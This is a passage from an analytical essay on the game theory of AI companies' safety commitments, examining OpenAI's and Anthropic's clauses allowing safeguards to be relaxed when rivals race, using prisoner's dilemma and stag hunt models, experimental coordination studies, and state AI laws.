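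Starting with restraint also had a drawback, because the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a finding could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company with a relaxation clause starts out restrained only if it admits that its models are dangerous enough to need restraint. Williams and Freund accept this justification for the change, and had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

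The general argument predates these clauses. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like a stag hunt, because the promise of reciprocity makes cooperating now more valuable and the threat of retaliation makes defecting less so. They concluded that models of a single encounter probably understate the prospects for responsible development. They also recommended that companies open up their work to one another in stages, to reduce the gain from defecting at any one stage.

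They cited OpenAI's promise, made the year before, to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise also made OpenAI's conduct depend on a rival's, but it did so by offering a reward. A careful leader that believed the promise would have had less to fear from slowing down.

### What the derivation assumes

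The table lets each company choose a plan only once, at the start. A company that could choose when to start racing would do better. Suppose A and B both know that the contest ends in December and that a response takes three months. A can hold back until the end of September and then race, which leaves B no time to respond. A gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5, or 3.5, compared with 3 from restraint throughout. B can work this out too and would want to race earlier, which gives A a reason to race earlier still, and this can continue until both race from the start.

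This is the standard problem with threats in a game with a known last round. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, states that in theory players do not cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a finite number of times, though it also cites findings that people cooperate more when they are uncertain how cooperative the other player is. The repeated version of the worked game avoids the problem because each round has a 75% chance of being followed by another, so players never know which round is the last.

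Whether AI development has a last round is disputed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield thought it might be a race to stay ahead with no finish line, which would support the case for matching. They also warned that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once. Anthropic's joining clause applies only to highly capable models, a threshold Anthropic says it intends to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors. The clause would therefore take effect around the time companies have most reason to think a finish line is near.

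The response also has to be quick and remove the first racer's advantage. If the rival takes more than half the contest to respond, or if the lead lasts even after the rival has matched the first racer's safeguards, racing alone can again be worth more than 3, as a later section shows. The two companies also have to be in similar positions, with no third developer whose conduct could trigger both their clauses.

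Each company must also be able to tell restraint from racing. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list several ways their model simplifies this, all of which apply here. Companies can invest more or less in safety instead of simply cooperating or defecting. They may defect by accident, because they failed to foresee the effects of investing little in safety. And if an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear breach for a rival to respond to, which lowers q and makes mistakes more common.

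The payoffs count only what happens to A and B. A holds back because B would otherwise race too, but if B carries out that threat, the public faces two careless developers instead of one. The payoff of 1 that each company then gets includes its own share of that danger, but the table omits everyone else's share.

The derivation also assumes that a company without a clause would have kept its safeguards while its rival raced. If it would have dropped them as quickly as a company with a clause, the companies were in a stag hunt before either published one.

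## The case that the promise leaves the incentives as they were

Suppose company A has never published anything about its competitors, and company B drops its safeguards. A does better by joining the race than by holding back alone, so it races as soon as it can. With a matching clause, A would face the same payoffs and make the same choice. The clause doesn't change A's options, and B can predict A's response without reading A's policy. If the companies are in a stag hunt, it is because they watch each other and can respond.

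Some people who think the clause changes nothing believe the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma and cannot get out of it by making promises. Others believe the companies were never in one, because racing is too dangerous for the company that does it.

### A promise that its author can rewrite

Under a matching promise, A may race if B races, and will hold back if B holds back. Only the commitment to hold back needs enforcement, because A would want to race anyway if B raced. If B is holding back and could not respond in time, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by keeping its word, so A has the most reason to rewrite its policy when B is relying on it.

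A company can easily rewrite its promise. Anthropic describes its policy as a "voluntary framework", and its Board approves changes without needing agreement from any rival or regulator. A company may still keep its word so that its rival keeps holding back, but this is the repeated-game argument from the previous section, and it applies equally to a company that has promised nothing. A later section discusses whether a statement that leaves the payoffs unchanged can still change what rivals believe.

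This argument compares a company that has the clause with one that has promised nothing, which may be the wrong comparison. A company that has promised restraint whatever its rivals do might take a long time to abandon that promise, whereas a clause can settle in advance who decides and on what evidence. If a clause cut the response lag from 0.6 of the contest to 0.25, the value of racing alone would fall from 3.4 to 2, enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But a clause can also slow the response, as OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation might.

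### How a known end unravels restraint

Suppose the contest lasts four quarters, and both companies know that in the fourth, one of them will build a system so capable that nothing its rival does afterwards will matter. Each quarter has the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each company sees what the other did before the next quarter begins. Both have promised to match each other. If they hold back all year, each gets 3 a quarter, or 12 in total.

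Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the beginning.

1. In the fourth quarter, B has no later quarter in which to respond. By racing, A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. So A races whatever happened earlier, and so does B.
2. In the third quarter, both know that they will race in the fourth anyway. Holding back now cannot earn the other's restraint later, and racing now cannot lose it. The third quarter is therefore a prisoner's dilemma on its own, and both race.
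3. The same reasoning applies to the second quarter and then to the first. Both race from the start, and each gets 4 for the year instead of 12.

The table shows the temptation behind each step by comparing A's total for the year if A follows the same plan as B with its total if A starts racing one quarter sooner.

| B's plan | A follows the same plan | A starts one quarter sooner |
|---|---|---|
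| Hold back all year | 12 | 14 |
| Race from the fourth quarter | 10 | 12 |
| Race from the third quarter | 8 | 10 |
| Race from the second quarter | 6 | 8 |
| Race from the first quarter | 4 | Not possible |

A gains 2 each time by starting before B does. A written clause cannot prevent this, because the reasoning starts from a quarter after which nobody can carry out a threat.

The argument holds only if both companies can identify the last quarter in advance, and the repeated game in the previous section has no such quarter. AI development may be closer to an intermediate case, in which the companies cannot predict when the decisive system will arrive but would recognize it when they were about to build it. Restraint could then survive the earlier quarters and fail in the last one, when the models are most dangerous.

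The argument also assumes that the last quarter, taken alone, is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, joint restraint is an equilibrium even though no quarter follows, so the unraveling need not start.

### Promises that do bind

Conditional promises can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, if nobody can break them. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a computer program that chooses for them and can read the other player's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Suppose B submits this program in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A gets 3 by submitting the same program. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets 1 at best. So it is an equilibrium for both players to submit this program, and both then cooperate.

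*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies a wider range of commitment devices, such as an agent whose instructions the player cannot revoke. In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, and the lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, including appearing without a lawyer, and it is better if the other spouse has also hired a flexible one.

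Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game, voluntary conditional commitments can support the same range of payoffs that the folk theorem gives for repeated games. That range includes the payoffs from both sides racing, so even binding commitments do not guarantee restraint.

These promises bind because the player gives up control. The program runs as its author wrote it, and the lawyer follows the instructions even if the client later regrets them. Each device also responds to the other device before anyone has acted, so a defector never gets the 5. In the worked game, this would be a response lag of zero. A company's policy has neither property. Its leaders decide at the time whether to follow it, and rivals can read the policy but learn about the company's conduct late and incompletely.

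What a promise is conditional on also matters. Two players who promise to copy each other's actions can keep their promises and still both defect. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each player's commitment device depend on the other player's device instead of the action it produces. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses depend on what rivals do, so two companies with joining clauses could still both race, even if a court enforced every word.

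Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against a program that behaved identically but was written differently. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the resulting equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice.

Shops make a similar, binding promise when they advertise that they will match any competitor's price. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in a market with few sellers, such clauses can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. A seller that cuts its price gains little if the others match it immediately. The shop makes this promise to its customers, who benefit from bringing in a competitor's advertisement and asking for the lower price. OpenAI's clause permits a response without requiring one, so nobody can claim a response the way a customer can claim the lower price.

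### When racing endangers the racer

The other argument is about the payoffs. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, partly because they assumed an arms race. She compared three games. In the first, an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In the second, if anyone builds, both players lose their 10, and each builder loses another 1. In the third, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of destruction, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. A player's expected payoffs are as follows.

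| What happens | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The player builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Building is better whatever the rival does if there is no chance of destruction, and holding back is always better if destruction is certain. At 50%, a player should do what the rival does, because a payoff of 0 beats −1 if the rival holds back, and −6 beats −10 if the rival builds. This is a stag hunt, and it needs neither repetition nor a promise. Mutual restraint is still hard to reach, because a player should hold back only if at least 80% sure that the rival will too.

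Under these rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and that extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If each player lost 100 instead of 10 from destruction, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of destruction reached about 8%.

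The same argument applies to the worked game. The 5 for racing alone should include the chance of disaster, but suppose whoever estimated it counted only revenue and reputation. They left out the expected private loss, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the company's own loss if one happens. Joint restraint is worth 3, so restraint becomes the best reply to restraint once the expected loss is more than 2. For example, a 10% chance of an accident that would lose the company 25 lowers the value of racing alone by 2.5, to 2.5.

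A's best reply when B races depends on who bears the loss from an accident. If an accident at either company would hurt both equally, and two racers are no more likely to cause one than a single racer, A faces the same loss of 2.5 whether or not it races. Racing then leaves A better off by 1, so the game is a stag hunt. If an accident hurts only the company that causes it, A gets −1.5 by racing alongside B and 0 by holding back, and restraint is better whatever B does.

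For a company that counts only its own money, the risk of an accident would have to be very high to produce an expected private loss of more than 2. The worst that an accident could do is wipe the company out, reducing the 5 to 0, so racing alone is worth less than 3 only if the probability of such an accident is above 40%. Leaders who also count their own lives and those of their families have much more to lose, so a far smaller risk could be enough.

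According to the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of doom exceeds W / (W + D). Here W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is, both compared with nobody building it. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. The post notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more. One reader replied that a leader might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make W very large for that leader.

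In some cases restraint may be the best reply to racing. Grace built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and each player's safety work partly helps the other. In one case the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety is certain to lose. AI that is not aligned with its makers' aims has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. In the model, the player still does best by putting everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the opponent, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning. A company in that position would hurt itself by using a matching clause to relax its safety commitments. Grace calls these models flawed and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should race.

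Two companies that are racing might be in a prisoner's dilemma or at the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, or they might have misjudged their own interests, so their behavior does not show which game they are in. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. That every city is hurrying does not show that hurrying is good for any of them.

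If both companies put the private loss above 2, each already wants to hold back for as long as the other does, with or without a clause. But they may disagree about the danger. Suppose A puts its loss at 3 and B puts its own at 1. B still expects 4 from racing alone, so it will hold back only if it expects A to respond. A's response therefore matters even though A doesn't want to race alone, and the case that the promise leaves the incentives unchanged depends on the first argument, that A would respond in the same way without a clause.

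### Whether the law makes the words binding

A law could supply some of the missing enforcement by making companies follow what they publish. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, does so to a limited extent. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

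The maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with what a company might gain by racing. In the original game, a penalty would make restraint the best reply to restraint only if it cost the racer more than 2 units of payoff. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. If one unit were worth a tenth of that revenue, or $50 million, the company would have to expect more than 100 maximum penalties to be deterred. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. The amendments also exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company that sincerely published a matching clause and later changed its mind.

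New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An amendment signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

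New York's power to penalize a company simply for departing from its own protocol is less clear. A 2025 New York Law Journal article, published before the amendment became law, described lawsuits over missing reports and false statements, and called the stakes "modest". Both states' laws may also face federal opposition. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies them as possible prime targets of an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard".

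A company that relaxed its safeguards as its matching clause allowed would still be complying with a duty to follow its own framework, even if that duty were strictly enforced. But the duty could make the clause's conditions enforceable. If OpenAI's clause were part of its Californian framework, the state could in principle penalize OpenAI for relaxing its safeguards without rigorous confirmation, or for lowering them all the way to its rival's level.

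OpenAI's matching clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), as its framework under the Californian law, and that document has no clause about competitors. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless additional measures sufficiently reduce the risk. Anthropic similarly says that its policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that it handles requirements that differ from the policy, such as California's definition of catastrophic risk, in separate documents.

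If OpenAI used its matching clause, it would still have to comply with the Frontier Governance Framework or change it. OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the framework, and the company promises to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. A rival relying on the old text might not learn of a change until a month after OpenAI made it.

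## The case that racing is the safer bet even when restraint is an equilibrium

Suppose both companies have matching clauses that turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Joint racing is still an equilibrium, and on the pessimistic view the companies will both race. A company that doesn't trust its rival to wait will race to avoid being the only one that waits.

### Two standards for choosing between equilibria

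John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the standards of payoff dominance (the better equilibrium for everyone) and risk dominance (the safer one) in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In a game with two players and two choices each, risk dominance depends on what each player would lose if they alone switched away from an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*.

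In the worked game, a company loses 1 by leaving joint restraint and 0.25 by leaving joint racing. Multiplying the two companies' losses gives 1 for restraint and about 0.06 for racing, so joint restraint is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The belief threshold is only 0.2, so a company that thinks its rival is four times as likely to race as to hold back still does no worse by holding back.

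So the pessimistic view is wrong about the worked game as it stands. It needs different numbers or more players.

Racing can become the safer bet if a betrayed company loses more than a few months. Its best staff might leave, or its investors might refuse to fund the next model. Suppose holding back against a racer is worth −7 a year instead of 0, with the same three-month response. A company that matches a racer then gets 0.25 × (−7) + 0.75 × 1 = −1, compared with 1 from racing at the start. Leaving joint racing now lowers a company's payoff by 2, and the belief threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Racing becomes risk-dominant once the payoff from holding back alone falls below −3. A slower response also raises the threshold, as a later section shows.

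Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the problem with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if they decline. If you both accept, you both win, and neither of you has any reason to cheat. But you should accept only if you are at least 90% sure the other person will, and van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

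Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so in their theory players would choose joint restraint even where racing was safer. One argument for this ranking is that the players know they would talk each other into the better equilibrium if they could, so they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this almost assumes that the group reasons as one. They also note that Harsanyi and Selten knew their justification for the ranking was questionable. Harsanyi himself dropped the ranking in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the standard.

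### What more rivals do to the threshold

Now suppose that holding back is worthwhile only if every company does it. A company that holds back gets 3 if all its rivals do too and 0.75 if any of them races. A company that races gets 2 if all its rivals hold back and 1 otherwise. A company should still hold back if the probability that all its rivals will is at least 0.2. If four rivals decide independently, each must hold back with a probability of about 0.67 to reach that threshold, because 0.67⁴ is about 0.2.

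| Number of rivals | Probability of restraint needed from each | Chance that all restrain if each is 50% likely to | Chance that all restrain if each is 80% likely to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.17 |

Whether racing is the "safer" choice for five companies depends on which theory of safety one uses. The main theories agree when there are two players, but van Damme and Carlsson show that they generally give different answers when there are more. Werner Güth and Bernd Kalkofen proposed choosing the action that is best if each of the other players is independently equally likely to take either action. With four rivals, the chance of unanimous restraint is then 0.06, well below the 0.2 needed for restraint to be safer, so racing is the safer choice. Under this test, restraint is safer only for a company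 with one or two rivals.

Harsanyi and Selten's own definition of risk dominance is more favorable to restraint. They imagine an outside observer who knows that each company expects its rivals either all to hold back or all to race, but not how likely the company thinks each is. In the worked game, a company holds back if it puts the chance of joint restraint at 0.2 or more. If every belief from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the observer expects each company to hold back with probability 0.8, so the last column of the table applies. With four rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.41, which is above the 0.2 threshold, so restraint is still risk-dominant. Racing becomes risk-dominant only when a company has eight or more rivals.

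Both tests assume that the companies decide independently, which is probably too pessimistic. Companies read the same news and hire from the same pool of people. If all the rivals were sure to act alike, the threshold would stay at 0.2 however many there were. But a single frightening event, such as a rumor that one laboratory was close to a decisive system, could push them all towards racing.

Whether restraint requires unanimity matters more. If restraint were still worthwhile when one of the four rivals raced, each rival would need to hold back with a probability of only about 0.42 instead of 0.67. The clauses are closer to requiring unanimity, since one careless rival can trigger OpenAI's clause and keep Anthropic's joining clause from applying. But neither clause requires a company to race, so one racer would not necessarily end restraint everywhere.

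### What people do when they cannot talk

Economists have tested these ideas by paying people to play coordination games without communication. The best-known large-group experiment is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Crawford (1997) describes its design in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*. In groups of 14 to 16, each player chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and saw the group's lowest effort after every round. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own.

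If everyone chose an effort of 7, each player earned $1.30 a round, compared with $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Raising effort by one unit costs a player 10 cents and brings in 20 cents if everyone else's effort is at least as high as the new level, so it pays only if the chance of that is at least one half. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, a player would have to be about 95% sure of each of the other 15.

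Players began with widely differing efforts. In experiments of this kind, starting with the one by van Huyck and colleagues, play tended to settle quickly on the lowest effort, the worst equilibrium for everyone. The same people also played in pairs, with a new partner each round, so each player had to be sure of only one other person. Crawford observes that in a simplified version with two effort levels, most people choose the higher one in small groups but not in large ones. Five companies are closer to a small group, and the worked game is also more forgiving because its threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.5.

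Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) studied three two-player stag hunts, each with a belief threshold of 0.8, which made hare risk-dominant. For each game, 64 people in eight groups played 75 rounds with randomly chosen partners. The games differed in how much a player lost by hunting stag alone, which was 0.36, 0.8 or 8 times the gain from both hunting stag rather than both hunting hare.

In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) reanalyzed the data. The share hunting stag fell from 53% in the first round to 31% in the eighth in the game with the largest penalty for mistakes, and from 70% to 55% in the middle game. In the game with the smallest penalty, it fell only from 75% to 71%, counting a later experiment with equivalent payoffs. The belief threshold therefore doesn't fully explain behavior, because people with the same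 threshold move towards the safe choice more readily when the penalty for a mistake is larger. In the worked game, holding back against a racer lowers a player's payoff by 0.25, only an eighth of the difference between joint restraint and joint racing.

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each, but the other payoffs varied by game. These are the results for eight of the games. Stag is risk-dominant in games with a threshold below 0.50.

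| Belief threshold for stag | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 0.32 | 81% | 96% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

People generally hunted stag more often when the threshold was lower, but risk dominance alone did not reliably predict their choices. With a threshold of 0.47, where stag was risk-dominant, only 40% chose it by the end, fewer than in the game with a threshold of 0.80. Groups also varied widely. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, one session ended with more than 90% hunting stag and another with less than 20%. Ordinary risk aversion does not seem to explain the failures to hunt stag, since behavior was much the same when Dal Bó and colleagues paid people in a way designed to make them risk-neutral.

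The worked game, with its threshold of 0.2, falls just outside the easiest case in the table. If companies behaved like these students, nearly all would hold back, at least when they had only one rival. But players do not always choose the better equilibrium, even when it is also the safer one. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half the players chose the strategy favored by both payoff dominance and risk dominance.

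### When players can answer a betrayal

Repeated prisoner's dilemmas are the closest experiments to matching clauses, because a player who defects can expect the other player to respond in a later round. Blonski and Spagnolo showed how to find a belief threshold for these games by reducing them to a choice between always defecting and the unforgiving Trigger strategy. The reduced game can be a stag hunt like Skyrms's example in the first section.

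Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011, 2018) found that cooperation depended on this threshold. The 2018 analysis pooled data from 15 articles. When Trigger was not risk-dominant, few people cooperated in the first round, and changes in the threshold made little difference, even where cooperation was an equilibrium. When it was risk-dominant, cooperation rose as the threshold fell.

This is the best experimental evidence for the pessimistic view. A clause that barely makes restraint an equilibrium might achieve almost nothing. In Skyrms's example the threshold is two thirds, so we should expect little cooperation, even though two Trigger players would both do well. The repeated version of the worked game, with four rounds on average and a threshold of 0.2, is among the games where people cooperate more. The evidence therefore supports holding clauses to a demanding standard rather than predicting that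 they will generally fail.

Some people are also more willing than others to risk cooperating. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who hunted stag in a simple coordination game were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games. A company's estimate of whether its rival will cooperate may therefore depend partly on who runs the rival, and may have to change when the rival's leaders do.

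### A model of the AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how unsafe development might spread among AI teams. Two teams race through development steps towards a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips them and moves at a faster speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams can always be safe, always be unsafe, or play tit-for-tat, which is close to a relaxation clause that the company always uses.

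Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else. They then calculated which strategies the population would use most over the long run. They did not assume that teams reason their way to an equilibrium.

When the race is short and the prize dwarfs the income earned along the way, the results fall into three zones:

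- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safety is better for the teams collectively, and safe play spreads.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), safety is still better collectively, but unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- If p is below 1 − 1/s, unsafe play spreads and also pays the teams more on average.

For unsafe teams that move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78, so a disaster risk of 0.7 falls between them. Suppose the prize is worth 100 for each round that a safe team would need to reach it, and ignore the much smaller income and costs of each round. Two safe teams share the prize and get 50 a round each. An unsafe team racing against a safe one takes the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 150 a round if there is no disaster and 0.3 × 150, or 45, on average at a risk of 0.7. Two unsafe teams get half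 of that each, 22.5, and a safe team that loses to an unsafe one gets roughly nothing.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Game | Belief threshold for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 60 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 0.7 | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | Stag hunt | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 15 | Stag hunt | 0.43 |

The dilemma zone thus contains two different games. At this speed, it is a prisoner's dilemma for risks between 0.33 and 0.67, where safety is not an equilibrium. It is the pessimists' stag hunt only between 0.67 and 0.78, where both teams could stay safe but each would have to be very sure that the other would do so. The payoffs imply this split, although Han and colleagues treat the zone as a whole.

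Copying the other team's last move made no difference to these boundaries. In a short race, an unsafe team that gets ahead in the first round still collects the entire prize after its rival responds, so the threat of a response doesn't deter it. In a long race, where most of the money comes from the individual rounds, the threat did confine unsafe play to lower levels of risk.

Adding teams makes the short race worse. With five teams, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one unsafe team is enough to win the prize. This is the same unanimity problem as before, except that a team loses more by trusting the wrong rival.

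In the model, the collective good is just the teams' average payoff. A disaster hurts the unsafe team, and in an extended version its competitors too, but never the public. The zone in which recklessness is supposedly better for everyone may therefore be much smaller once the public's losses are included. The model also assumes a hundred players who copy one another, which poorly represents a few companies that plan years ahead. It is more useful for showing how unsafe conduct could become normal without anyone intending it than for predicting what five companies would do.

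Two years later, many of the same researchers extended the model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), letting teams agree to be safe before they raced. An agreement held only if both teams joined it. If a team broke it, either the other team or an outside institution could punish that team by slowing it down. This produced much more safe play in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. Some of the simulated teams promised safety and then raced, so the sanctions were important to the result. The companies' matching clauses contain no such sanctions.

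### The optimists' reply

Optimists can accept that racing is sometimes the safer bet but deny that companies will choose it. Risk dominance describes how a player would choose knowing little about the others, whereas real companies have a shared history. If they have kept similar safeguards for years, each has reason to put the probability that its rivals will show restraint far above one half. A relaxation clause helps by making restraint the starting point.

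The experiments give this reply some support. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled earlier studies covering 970 people, and some groups in those studies reached perfect cooperation by the eighth round even though hare was risk-dominant. Familiarity seems to explain part of the variation. Among games with a threshold of 0.8, people hunted stag more often in experiments where the same two players could expect to meet more times. Brown students also chose stag far more often when they played a single stag hunt instead of 16 at once, including in a game where hare was risk-dominant. AI companies meet the same few rivals in every round, though they also compete in several markets at once.

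In Crawford's explanation of why history matters so much, players start out very unsure of one another and gradually learn what to expect, until they settle into an equilibrium. Their early doubts affect which equilibrium they reach, and that effect lasts long after the doubts are gone. A few years of visible restraint could therefore have lasting effects, but so could an early scare.

Precedent may be weaker than it looks, though. Groups that cooperated in the past may have done so because their members were unusually willing to take risks, in which case they would have cooperated again anyway. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* describes an experiment that separated the effect of precedent from that of members' willingness to take risks by assigning histories at random. Precedent still mattered, but less than the earlier comparisons had suggested.

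Players who cooperate in an easy game may also stop when they move to a harder one. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had people play a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups that had learned to cooperate in the stag hunt did not keep cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, although cooperation was possible there too. Nor did failing to cooperate in the dilemma stop groups from cooperating in the stag hunt. If the arrival of far more capable models raises the reward for racing alone, companies may learn little from their past restraint.

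A visible first move avoids much of this problem, because a company that can see its rival holding back does not have to guess. In the worked game with four rivals, a company needs a 0.67 probability that each will hold back. Once two have visibly committed, it needs only 0.45 for each of the other two, and once three have, it needs 0.20 for the last. Each commitment makes the next easier, so a few early movers might be enough to bring in the rest. Players in the experiments described here chose at the same time, so none could visibly move first. Their choices also lasted a single round, whereas a company has to hold back for months, and its rivals can rarely see whether it is doing so inside its laboratories. Public statements might partly make up for this if rivals have reason to believe them.

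## The case that the clause encourages others to drop safeguards

Public statements can also make rivals trust each other less. A company that publishes the conditions for weakening its safeguards tells every other company that weakening them can be acceptable. On the most hostile view of matching clauses, the harm from this message outweighs the benefit of threatening to weaken safeguards if a rival does.

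Suppose A promises full safeguards without conditions, then drops them because B has pulled ahead. A's staff, customers and critics can all see that it has broken its word. With a matching clause, A could describe the same decision as following its policy. A less careful company could then point to A when defending its own weak safeguards. And because the clause lets A drop safeguards only when a rival's fall short, A has an incentive to conclude that they do.

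The argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that a clause makes dropping safeguards less damaging to a company's reputation, that it rewards harsh judgments of rivals, and that other companies will copy it.

### What the critics said

The day after OpenAI published its clause, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the reaction in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. He took it as a signal that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" and said that competitive pressure governed OpenAI's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", but he was talking about companies racing to build artificial general intelligence and did not discuss the clause's terms. Others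 objected to different changes in the framework, and several experts praised OpenAI for publishing it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), predicted that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would "weaken the willingness of others to incur costs" and embolden people who wanted to go ahead regardless. He worried that pointing to worse companies would become "a basically universal excuse to go forward". In his view, the old footnote had read like a provision for emergencies, but Anthropic would now hold back only if everyone relevant did. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost.

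In other reactions Mowshowitz collected, Tegmark mocked Anthropic for asking people in 2024 to trust its safety promises and then dropping them in 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, said that AI companies promise to do something expensive for safety later and "renege as soon as the bill comes due", and that he could recall only one exception.

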